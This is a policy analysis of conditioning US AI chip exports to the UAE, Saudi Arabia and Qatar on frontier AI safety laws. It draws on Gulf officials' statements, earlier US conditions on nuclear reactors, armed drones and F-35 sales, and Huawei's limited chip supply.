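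Amodei's export proposals in the essay concern China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urged policymakers to avoid selling China advanced AI chips, crack down on smuggling and stop Chinese companies from copying American models' abilities without permission. He also supported restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

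Chip controls are part of Amodei's argument for slowing AI development. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A larger lead would give them more time for safety work.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, again called for "holding the line on export controls" and outlined US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and slower development at the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Amodei's essay also endorsed the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Of these three bills, only the Chip Security Act would directly change sales to the Gulf.

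Neither essay is known to mention the Gulf states or to propose withholding chips from countries without frontier AI regulation. Some of Amodei's language could still apply to them. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting democracies to keep their lead over "autocracies" as large as possible, and the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are monarchies. His company also supported the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped these countries' chip imports. However, Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* supported foreign caps in order to keep AI infrastructure in the United States, and passing a frontier AI law would not have exempted a country from them.

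Amodei's legislation could make relocation more tempting, depending on how Congress wrote it. If the speed limit covered only computing inside the United States, an American company could do the restricted research at Stargate UAE. If it covered American companies wherever their chips were, they would gain nothing by moving, but G42 could still do the same research.

### The United States has no comparable law

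Emirati officials could fairly point out that the United States has no federal frontier AI statute for them to match. BIS used a private letter to make Anthropic withdraw its best models in June 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Because the letter was private, it gave other countries no standard to copy.

Certification would make this double standard awkward. If the United States failed certification under the same International AI Organization rules, Taiwan would have to stop sending chips to American data centres. The US government would be very unlikely to join on those terms.

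One reply is that the exporter should regulate first, as O'Keefe's plan requires of every member. That will be difficult while President Trump opposes binding AI rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

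Smaller measures have a better chance. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of possible supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections. If these became law, Washington could ask Gulf states to adopt the same measures. A chip-access condition that expanded with US law would do less to prevent relocation at first, but it would be easier to defend.

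The EU has a law on frontier AI, so it would have better standing to demand safety rules in return for chips, but it has less control over the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that advanced chip factories need, so the Netherlands would have to pressure factories in Taiwan to influence a buyer in Riyadh.

Gulf governments have good reason to resent the condition as a double standard. But the double standard does not rebut the relocation argument, because weak American rules would not make an untested model trained in Abu Dhabi any less dangerous.

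### A cartel of rich countries

Countries that make chips and frontier models could use safety rules to protect their lead. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The paper also described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development through "regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times was defending China's interests, but other importers could suspect the same thing.

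Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a wider body to certify the most dangerous systems, in which the United Nations would work with regional organisations and independent assessors. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting the standards. Such a body would be more legitimate than a group of exporting states, though it would probably take longer to reach agreement. The exporting states would also have to follow its decisions when issuing licences, including decisions they disliked.

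O'Keefe proposes sharing the benefits and letting the recipients say which ones they want. The Gulf states are rich, so a vote on the standards would probably matter more to them than aid. They would also want to know that compliance would be enough to get chips. If G42 met every safety requirement and still received fewer chips than its American competitors, it would have good reason to think safety was a pretext.

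That suspicion would have some basis in past advice to Washington. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, recommended working with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the United States in AI computing power. Passing a frontier AI law would not satisfy such a condition.

### Laws that exist only on paper

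A government that badly wants chips can pass a law quickly and then neglect it. The UAE's personal data law, for instance, still lacked basic regulations more than four years after it took effect. A frontier AI law with the same gap would satisfy an exporter who looked only at the text.

Even the text of a jurisdiction's AI rules can be hard to judge. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms. But of the seventeen that define which models they cover, only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, along with a numerical threshold. The others rely on written descriptions or the kind of content a model produces. A certifier who checked only whether the rules covered a list of topics could pass nearly all of the jurisdictions, but would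 get far fewer clear answers by asking which models had to be tested.

The best reply is to check what the regulator has done. An exporter could ask for test reports, staff numbers, incident records and examples of releases that the regulator delayed. O'Keefe's combination of inspections, peer review and intelligence would help expose false claims. In the Gulf, inspectors would also need to check whether a regulator could refuse a state-owned company. If no company had yet trained a model that the law covered, the exporter would have to judge the regulator by its powers and budget.

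### Data centres that American companies run

A national law may seem unnecessary if American companies operate the chips. Two-thirds of Qatar's allowance is for data centres run by US companies, and OpenAI is the expected user of Stargate UAE. According to Alberto, OpenAI has said it will let independent evaluators inside the company. If those evaluators had access to all of OpenAI's training, they could monitor training runs in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas.

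This is a strong objection to a blanket ban. Refusing chips to an OpenAI site because the UAE lacked a law could stop work that already had more outside scrutiny than most. Exporters could instead apply the condition only to chips under local control, such as QAI's 100,000, and let American operators qualify through their own safety rules.

That exemption would have gaps. A cloud company may rent its chips to a developer with no safety framework, and OpenAI could change a voluntary commitment. If an American operator left, a Gulf company might take over the cluster. The exporter could require new approval for that transfer, much as BIS already can for a change of user.

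It would also treat Gulf companies worse than American companies operating in the Gulf. G42 has published its own safety framework, so it could reasonably ask to qualify in the same way. Certifying companies might produce results sooner than certifying states, but it would leave Gulf governments without their own regulators.

### Other sellers

A condition set by the United States alone would be less effective if the buyer could get similar chips elsewhere. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington has scrambled to make a counteroffer. In such a contest, each new American condition makes the Chinese bid more attractive, especially if Huawei does not ask for a safety law.

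In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that America should export computing power, but not to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle position after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned that too much control would cut US companies off from major markets, and recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Such deals could include safety requirements, but each additional demand on China or investment would leave Washington less leverage to obtain safety commitments.

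For now, the United States and its allies could enforce a common safety condition on chip access. O'Keefe put their share of the semiconductor supply chain at more than 90% by value in 2024, and US rules also apply to chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. But he concedes that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the agreement. The exporters would then have to bring China in and negotiate the safety standards with the country their current controls are meant to hold back.

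## How Gulf governments view outside conditions on technology

No Gulf government is known to have said how it would respond if an exporter asked for a frontier AI law in return for chips. The closest evidence is what officials say about AI rules in general and how their governments handled earlier US conditions on nuclear reactors, armed drones and fighter jets.

### Emirati officials want testing but no slowdown

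In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed Dario Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI, according to Arab News' *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*. About three weeks later Faisal Al Bannai, who advises the UAE's president and oversees the Technology Innovation Institute, dismissed the idea at a conference in Abu Dhabi, saying "Nobody is going to slow down," Khaleej Times reported.

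Al Bannai still wants independent reviews and common benchmarks for frontier models. He said the organisation that builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe. He prefers standards that change with the technology to regulations that stay unchanged for years. A chip condition requiring independent tests would therefore be closer to his position than one requiring a detailed statute.

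He also thinks scrutiny should depend on how an AI system is used, with more for one that controls traffic or chooses hospital tools than for one that writes emails. Frontier regulation is based on what a model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it, so people could agree on "independent testing" without noticing that they disagree about which models to test.

Al Bannai's idea of sovereign AI could be a greater obstacle to outside conditions. He said a country has to be able to test, modify and develop the technology it relies on, and that without control of a model's weights it is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". He was talking about foreign models, but the same reasoning applies to foreign rules, because the UAE would again depend on someone else's permission if an outside body could forbid TII to change or release its own model.

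In an interview, CNN's Becky Anderson asked Al Bannai how a government can check itself when it invests in, regulates, buys and builds AI. Al Bannai acknowledged the tension but said nobody would wait for a perfect formula. An exporter that wanted an independent Emirati regulator would have to press for more than this acknowledgment.

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, made two statements that seem to conflict. On 21 September, he said that too much focus on regulation can overshadow AI's practical benefits and that the UAE was "fixated" on having better access to technology than others, according to Khaleej Times' *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits* (2026). On 14 October, he called on governments to set a firm deadline for global AI regulations.

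The two positions are compatible if he objects mainly to rules that hold back the UAE alone. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports him saying that global talks fail because a country that signs an agreement puts itself "at a disadvantage" if its adversary doesn't join. He compared the problem to decades of efforts to control nuclear weapons. By that logic, he would object most to a safety condition that applied only to the UAE, and would more easily accept one that also covered Saudi Arabia, Qatar and other large buyers.

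Al Olama would start with the most extreme risks, but his first example was autonomous weapons that decide to kill, not the testing of frontier models. Like Al Bannai, he thinks "that train has left the station" and it is too late to debate whether to slow down.

The UAE has been stricter about its own use of AI. Al Olama said that no AI agent in government may make a decision that could affect someone's livelihood. Officials reviewed all government services and ruled out automation for about 30% of them because the risk of an error was too high. Every federal AI agent has to connect to a "control tower" that logs what it does, and people and other agents audit it continuously. This is the minister's description, and it concerns government services rather than model development. But it suggests that Emirati leaders don't object to close monitoring, at least when they run it themselves.

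### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi officials speak more favourably of regulation, but they insist that each state should write its own. Speaking for the Arab Group at the United Nations in June 2026, Saudi Arabia said that states should be central to any future regulatory mechanism and keep their sovereign right to design national policies, according to Shafaqna's *Saudi Arabia calls for stronger global cooperation on AI governance at UN*. Saudi Arabia also called for coordinated action against misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks.

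A condition that required a Saudi law could fit that position if the Saudi government could draft the law itself. Requiring Saudi Arabia to copy an American or European text, or to get foreign approval for individual models, would conflict with it.

Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), warned a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September that faster innovation could increase the dangers if AI systems make important decisions without enough oversight. The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in Arabic that he did not want to slow innovation, only to ensure that governance keeps up and people keep their role. He also said that Saudi Arabia was working on a comprehensive AI framework, but did not say whether it would be binding or cover frontier models.

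In November SDAIA described artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) as one of several possible futures that Saudi Arabia should prepare for early. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development* reports that SDAIA favours a gradual approach that starts with ethical principles and then adds risk frameworks. An exporter who wanted a frontier law within a year would be asking SDAIA to move faster in the direction it already favours.

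The same article reports SDAIA's claim that Saudi Arabia had developed eight large language models by 2025, five of them "world-leading". None is known to match the best American models, but a government that considers itself a leading developer may see limits on training frontier models as a real loss, even if its companies are years from training one.

In September, Saudi Arabia's communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, went to Silicon Valley to attract AI companies with offers of computing power, capital and customers. He said the kingdom was working with the private sector on more than 14 GW of computing capacity, over twice Humain's target for 2034. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) does not mention looser safety rules as part of the offer. This is mild evidence against the fear that the Gulf states are advertising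 themselves as a refuge from regulation, but a minister would have little reason to promise looser rules in public.

Qatari statements are too general to predict whether Qatar would accept a safety condition. When Qatar launched the AI company QAI in December 2025, its chairman, Abdulla Al Misnad, said the company wanted AI's effects on industry to be "guided by trust". Computer Weekly's *Qatar launches Qai to accelerate national and regional AI ambitions* reports that QAI also means to offer foreign AI companies a "well-regulated" way into the Gulf market.

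### Reactions to the July and November rules

The UAE celebrated the July 2026 rule as a mark of status. *Major US boost for UAE*, by Ata in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, reported that Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state, pointed out that the UAE was the first Arab country in group A:5 and said the decision showed international confidence in its export controls. The article did not mention that the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027. *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, an explainer by Varghese in the same newspaper, said that approved organisations would now get AI chips freely.

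Al Hajeri presented American trust as something the UAE had earned through its own compliance system. The UAE might be more receptive to a safety condition if it could describe the condition in the same way, as proof of a high standard.

No Gulf government is known to have publicly objected to the November rule. They had fairly little reason to, since it mainly restricts Chinese customers and leaves the UAE's exemption in place. They can also use the comment period, which is still open, or complain privately.

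A Gulf government's silence about an outside condition is weak evidence that it accepts the condition. In July President Trump announced that a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia was "totally subject" to the kingdom joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text that both governments had just signed contained no such condition. Saudi officials avoided contradicting Trump and talked about commercial opportunities, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). But The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia was unlikely to join.

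### Public opinion

Public opinion probably constrains Gulf leaders less than it constrains American ones. Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament, and the UAE's Federal National Council is advisory. Most UAE residents are foreigners and cannot vote for the council.

The governments pay attention to how people feel about AI, but they mostly treat fear of it as a problem of education. Al Olama said people fear what they do not understand. Each year on 29 October the UAE texts every resident a suggested prompt to try, and it runs a programme to train a million "super prompters". Saudi Arabia says more than 1.2 million people have taken part in its national training programme. These figures show how hard both states are promoting AI but do not measure whether the public approves of it.

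Jobs could be a more sensitive subject, as the Emirati ban on agents that make decisions about people's livelihoods suggests. But people who fear unemployment would not necessarily support testing frontier models. A small number of senior officials would probably decide how to respond to a safety condition, so their past decisions are a better guide than public fears about jobs.

### Four earlier cases

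| Case | What the US required | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, UAE | No uranium enrichment or reprocessing, and stronger inspections | The UAE accepted in 2009 | The UAE built four reactors |
| Nuclear power, Saudi Arabia | The same | Saudi Arabia refused for more than a decade | The US dropped both demands in 2026 |
| Armed drones, UAE and Saudi Arabia | No sale for years | Both bought Chinese drones | The US later eased its policy |
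| F-35 fighters, UAE | Limits on operation, and concerns about China | The UAE suspended talks in 2021 | No completed sale is publicly known |

### How the UAE gave up uranium enrichment

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need less than 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, another bomb material, from used fuel. A country with either technology can therefore get much closer to a weapon without openly starting a weapons programme.

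US companies can export reactors only to countries that have a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. That section does not require the buyer to give up enrichment, but the UAE gave up both enrichment and reprocessing, and was the first US partner to do so in an agreement of this type. Before US exports could begin, the UAE also had to accept the Additional Protocol, which strengthens the inspection powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and lets its inspectors visit sites without nuclear material to look for undeclared activities.

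The UAE had already chosen this policy. In a March 2008 white paper it said it would buy nuclear fuel abroad instead of making its own, and Article 7 of the agreement turned that into a legal obligation. U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), which contains the text and President Obama's message about it, shows what the UAE got in return:

- The United States would try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel.
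- The UAE's terms would be "no less favorable" than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons.
- Either side could ask for a review at any time, though changes would need both sides' agreement.

If the UAE broke the ban, the United States could end the cooperation and demand its equipment back, but would have to pay fair market value for it.

The Emirati government was proud of its nuclear energy agreement with the United States. The UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009) called the Emirati approach a "new global gold standard". Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador who signed the agreement, used the same phrase 16 years later about the security of AI chips.

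The promise came under strain in 2015, when the United States and other powers reached a deal that let Iran enrich uranium. Ed Royce, a Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Al Otaiba had told him that the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its pledge. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its position, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. The UAE is not known to have started enriching uranium since.

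### How Saudi Arabia refused the same condition

Saudi Arabia initially seemed willing to follow the same path. In a non-binding 2008 memorandum, it said it intended to buy its fuel on international markets. It later changed its mind and for more than a decade would not agree to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol.

Saudi officials have given several reasons for opposing a condition against enriching uranium. The kingdom says it has between 1% and 4% of the world's uranium and could earn more by processing it at home, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal*. That commercial case is doubtful, because a 2022 report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency found that the known Saudi deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine. J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* reports that Saudi Arabia also argues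 the condition treats members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unequally, since the treaty lets members enrich under inspection.

The third reason is Iran. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". Giving up enrichment would have made that threat less believable.

Washington gave way in July 2026 on a civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), which analyses the documents the administration sent to Congress. A separate arrangement lets IAEA inspectors visit on short notice, but only at sites used for cooperation with the United States. After a two-year joint study, the two governments may agree to allow uranium enrichment in Saudi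 Arabia to 5%, and after a further study to 20%.

Saudi Arabia has not secured everything it wanted. It still needs American agreement to enrich uranium under the deal, and Trump wrote in July that there would be "no enrichment of material", according to Al Majalla's *Still alive*. On 3 December AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later that month, but said the new Congress could make it hard to carry out. The demand about the Abraham Accords is also unresolved.

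Saudi Arabia got better terms than the UAE, but its resistance has also delayed its nuclear program. The UAE completed its fourth reactor at Barakah in 2024, while Saudi Arabia was still considering bids for its first two.

Under the 2009 agreement, the UAE can now ask for the same terms as Saudi Arabia, but it is not known to have done so. Ganapathy (2026), in *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, does not expect it to renegotiate immediately, but thinks it would react if Saudi Arabia began enriching uranium. Nour Eid, a researcher on nuclear policy in the Middle East, told DW that the UAE's programme was always more about the prestige of being the first Arab nation with nuclear power than about military ambitions. If so, the UAE may be in no hurry to give up its "gold standard".

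### Armed drones

The United States refused for years to sell armed drones to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, mainly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries. Members are supposed to refuse by default to export any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, which includes the larger American armed drones. The UAE was able to buy an unarmed version of the Predator.

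Both Gulf states bought armed drones from China, which is not a member of the regime. The Chinese Wing Loong and CH-4 were available and could find and strike targets, though they were less capable than the best American models.

The United States relaxed its position in 2020, when the first Trump administration reinterpreted the regime and stopped presuming denial for slower drones. In January 2021 the UAE agreed to buy 18 MQ-9B drones for almost $3 billion, according to the *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021). The July 2026 rule also removed restrictions on American support for the UAE's own drone programmes.

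American officials had offered neither state a condition it could meet to get armed drones. The case therefore provides evidence about what happens after a refusal, but little about how Gulf governments respond to demands.

### The F-35 talks

The drones were part of a package worth about $23 billion, which also included up to 50 F-35 fighters. The two governments signed it on 19 January 2021, the day before President Biden took office.

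The F-35 sale soon slowed. American officials were worried about the UAE's relations with China, including its use of Huawei equipment in its 5G network (Reuters, 2021, *UAE told the U.S. it will suspend talks on F-35 jets*). The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a cost-benefit analysis (Karam, 2021, *UAE suspends discussions with US on F-35 sale over sovereignty concerns*).

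Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said the rules on how a buyer uses and protects American equipment were "universal, nonnegotiable and not specific to the UAE", as quoted in Defense Mirror's *UAE Freezes F-35 Purchase Talks, Washington Says End-user Requirements Nonnegotiable*.

A few days before suspending the talks, the UAE agreed to buy 80 Rafale fighters from France for €14 billion. The Soufan Center (2021), a security research organisation, interpreted the purchase as an attempt to make Washington drop its remaining conditions. That interpretation is compatible with the Emirati official's statement to reporters, carried in an AFP report on SpaceWar, that the United States was still the country's "preferred provider" of advanced equipment. If the purchase was meant as pressure, it does not seem to have worked.

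### What separated acceptance from refusal

The closest comparison is between two cases involving the UAE and Huawei. In 2021 the UAE would not satisfy American concerns about its ties with China to get the F-35, but about two years later the Emirati company G42 gave up Huawei equipment to get AI chips.

One difference is that France could sell the UAE a good fighter, while nobody outside the United States could sell G42 large numbers of chips as good as Nvidia's. The drone case fits this explanation too. But the demands also differed in size, since replacing the equipment in one company's data centres is a smaller concession than changing a national phone network and accepting limits on how the air force flies its planes. With only two cases, it is hard to tell how much each difference mattered.

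Saudi Arabia did not give in over enrichment, even though it had no substitute supplier. It often said that it could turn to China or Russia, and a commentator close to the royal court repeated the warning in July 2026, according to Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. The threat was believable for reactors, since Russian and Chinese companies were among the bidders, but less so for enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that neither country has supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology, and that Russia prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors.

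Saudi Arabia could hold out because it had plenty of oil and gas for its power plants. It also saw enrichment as a possible answer to an Iranian bomb. The UAE wanted reactors sooner and had no enrichment programme to close.

Who could take credit also seems to have mattered. The UAE announced its nuclear policy before it signed the agreement, then promoted it as a model for others. It could not take credit for the F-35 conditions, because they were standard American terms. Kirby's assurance that every buyer faced the same rules did not persuade the UAE, so equal treatment alone is not enough.

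### How far the comparisons hold for chips

The UAE's nuclear agreement is the closest precedent for a safety condition. It gave the UAE access to useful nuclear technology but ruled out a dangerous use that the country did not yet need. A frontier AI law could similarly let G42 run data centres while restricting the training of dangerous models, which no Gulf company is known to be doing.

However, the UAE may value the option of frontier training more than it valued enrichment. It could buy nuclear fuel instead of enriching uranium, and the United States promised to help with the supply. Al Bannai explicitly rejects the AI equivalent, depending on foreign models whose weights the UAE does not control. An exporter could make the bargain more attractive by promising reliable access to chips, which none of the published US terms guarantees for long.

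Inspection would also be harder to arrange for AI. In 2009, the UAE could adopt an existing international standard. 144 states have now ratified an Additional Protocol, and the United States has its own version. AI has no comparable inspectorate, and there is no US federal law for the UAE to copy. The UAE could have an opportunity to help write a standard, which it might then accept more readily.

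Waiting for chips would hurt Saudi Arabia much more than waiting for reactors. Its nuclear talks lasted through three American presidencies. In that time, a company without new AI chips would fall several generations behind, and Humain would have no customers for its planned data centres. The kingdom would therefore probably not resist a condition on chips for as long as its refusal to rule out uranium enrichment suggests.

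But the outcome of that refusal could encourage Gulf governments to resist. Members of both US parties had supported the nuclear conditions for years. As a senator, Marco Rubio co-wrote a bill to impose them on Saudi Arabia, and as secretary of state he helped to present an agreement that left them out. The defence act for fiscal year 2020 in effect required the Additional Protocol, but it let the president waive this by sending Congress a justification, which the administration did in November 2025. Gulf officials could reasonably expect the US to drop a safety condition on chips in the same way, especially if Congress included a similar waiver.

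The UAE has a particular reason to be wary of outside conditions on technology, because it accepted strict nuclear terms early and its neighbour later got looser ones. The United States already treats the three Gulf chip buyers differently, so the UAE would probably want a promise that Saudi Arabia and Qatar could not get chips without the same safety rules.

The drone case involved a refusal, so it is a poor guide to how the Gulf states would react to a condition. It is more relevant to a total ban on chips for countries without frontier regulation, if those countries were not told what they had to do to end it. Even then, switching suppliers is harder for AI chips than for drones, because a drone can work well on its own, while AI chips need software, networking and thousands of identical chips.

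The F-35 talks show that the UAE may walk away from an important purchase when it thinks the seller would keep too much control. American rules already limit who may use the Gulf's chips, and G42 and Humain have accepted that. But a foreign regulator that could stop an Emirati training run, or decide whether TII may release a model, would interfere with the UAE's own use of the technology. Such control would be closer than the chip rules to the "sovereign operational restrictions" the UAE rejected in 2021.

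The F-35 case is less predictive now because the political situation has changed. In 2021 the UAE was widening its relations with other powers because it thought the United States was turning away from the Middle East, according to the Soufan Center. In 2026 Emirati forces fought on the American side against Iran, and the UAE received its new export status partly as a reward. It now has more to lose from a dispute with Washington, but it may also feel that it has already earned its chips.

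## What the Gulf states could do if access were cut

If the United States cut off advanced AI chips, the Gulf states could not buy replacements in the quantities they plan, at least through 2027. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot make enough even for Chinese customers, although supporters of chip sales warn that a US refusal would push the Gulf towards China, as an earlier refusal did with armed drones. The Gulf states could more easily use computing power abroad, run freely available models on the chips they already have, and pressure Washington.

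### What Huawei can supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4% for 2026, even though it generously assumes that Huawei makes two million chips. Its estimate for 2027 is 2%.

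The table compares Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra with the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip meant for training models and generating answers.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $37,000 | $40,000 |

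The price of Huawei's chip has risen by 20% to 50% in under two months, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*. At the new price, the same amount of 8-bit computing costs nearly five times as much with Huawei as with Nvidia. The gap is smaller for running trained models, which often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Huawei's chip offers about half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's for nearly the same price.

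Matching the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would take about 500,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, a third of all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. The full gigawatt, whose later phases should have faster chips, would provide 2.02 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

Huawei has few AI chips to spare for export. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the company, said in September that it had no plan for a full international expansion because it could not satisfy demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed large orders there. Xu said Huawei supplies limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but he did not name them.

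The main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the US tightened its controls in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, face the same shortage and have also raised their prices.

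Chinese supply could grow by the end of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be enough for at least five sites the size of Stargate UAE, if Chinese customers left enough chips for export.

Software is another obstacle, because Huawei's programming system, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Running models on Ascend chips has gone better. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for them before releasing it in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*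 reports that Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT next year.

A Gulf government could run a ministry's chatbot on Huawei chips fairly soon, but training a frontier model on them would be much riskier.

### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Huawei offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 but did not complete a sale. According to Stan (2026), *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, Huawei offered only its second-best chip because it could not make enough of its best one.

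In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. It proposed 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training and another 600 chips for running models, and construction would take 12 months. Together, the 2,008 chips would at most match the 8-bit speed of about 400 Blackwell Ultras, which fit in six racks.

Washington still reacted quickly. The State Department tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. 최 reports in *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안* that US officials also warned that anyone who used Huawei's AI chips without US approval could face legal penalties. Huawei bid with iFlytek, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and their proposal included systems to recognise people and vehicles.

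Soon after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200 MW data centre built on Nvidia technology. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, treats this as a sign that China's technology ties in the region are broad but shallow.

It is too early to call Egypt an American victory, though. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* found no public evidence that the three American companies had agreed to take part or that Washington had made a formal offer. In October, an Egyptian investment executive said that developers had committed to only about 20 MW of the 400 to 500 MW in the country's four largest announced projects, according to EnterpriseAM's *A consortium is forming to take an equity stake* (2026). Another executive said a 20 MW AI data centre would cost $600 million or more, so $1 billion would pay for at most about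 33 MW.

The Egyptian episode shows how a Gulf state could use a Chinese offer as a bargaining tool. A bid worth six racks of Nvidia chips was enough to get the State Department's attention. But Egypt wanted few chips, whereas G42 would have to threaten to buy hundreds of thousands from Huawei, and American officials know Huawei cannot deliver that many.

### Chinese companies already in the Gulf

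Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, according to a count by Lee's employer, a US-funded broadcaster. Many concern surveillance or smart cities. The largest agreement with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. By comparison, 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips cost about $1.4 billion.

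Saudi Arabia is still adding to these ties. Tencent's cloud business is expanding in Riyadh, according to *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth* (Jambi, 2026). In November Tencent Cloud (2026) announced that it would host computing capacity for OmniOps, a Saudi company that runs AI models for businesses. *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia has also turned to the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model.

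Saudi Arabia made its deals with Chinese companies after the US had authorised chip exports to Humain, so they can't have been a response to being refused chips. The deals also weaken the argument that selling American chips keeps Chinese companies out. If the US did refuse, Saudi Arabia would probably buy Chinese cloud services and models sooner, but there are too few Chinese chips for it to replace American ones.

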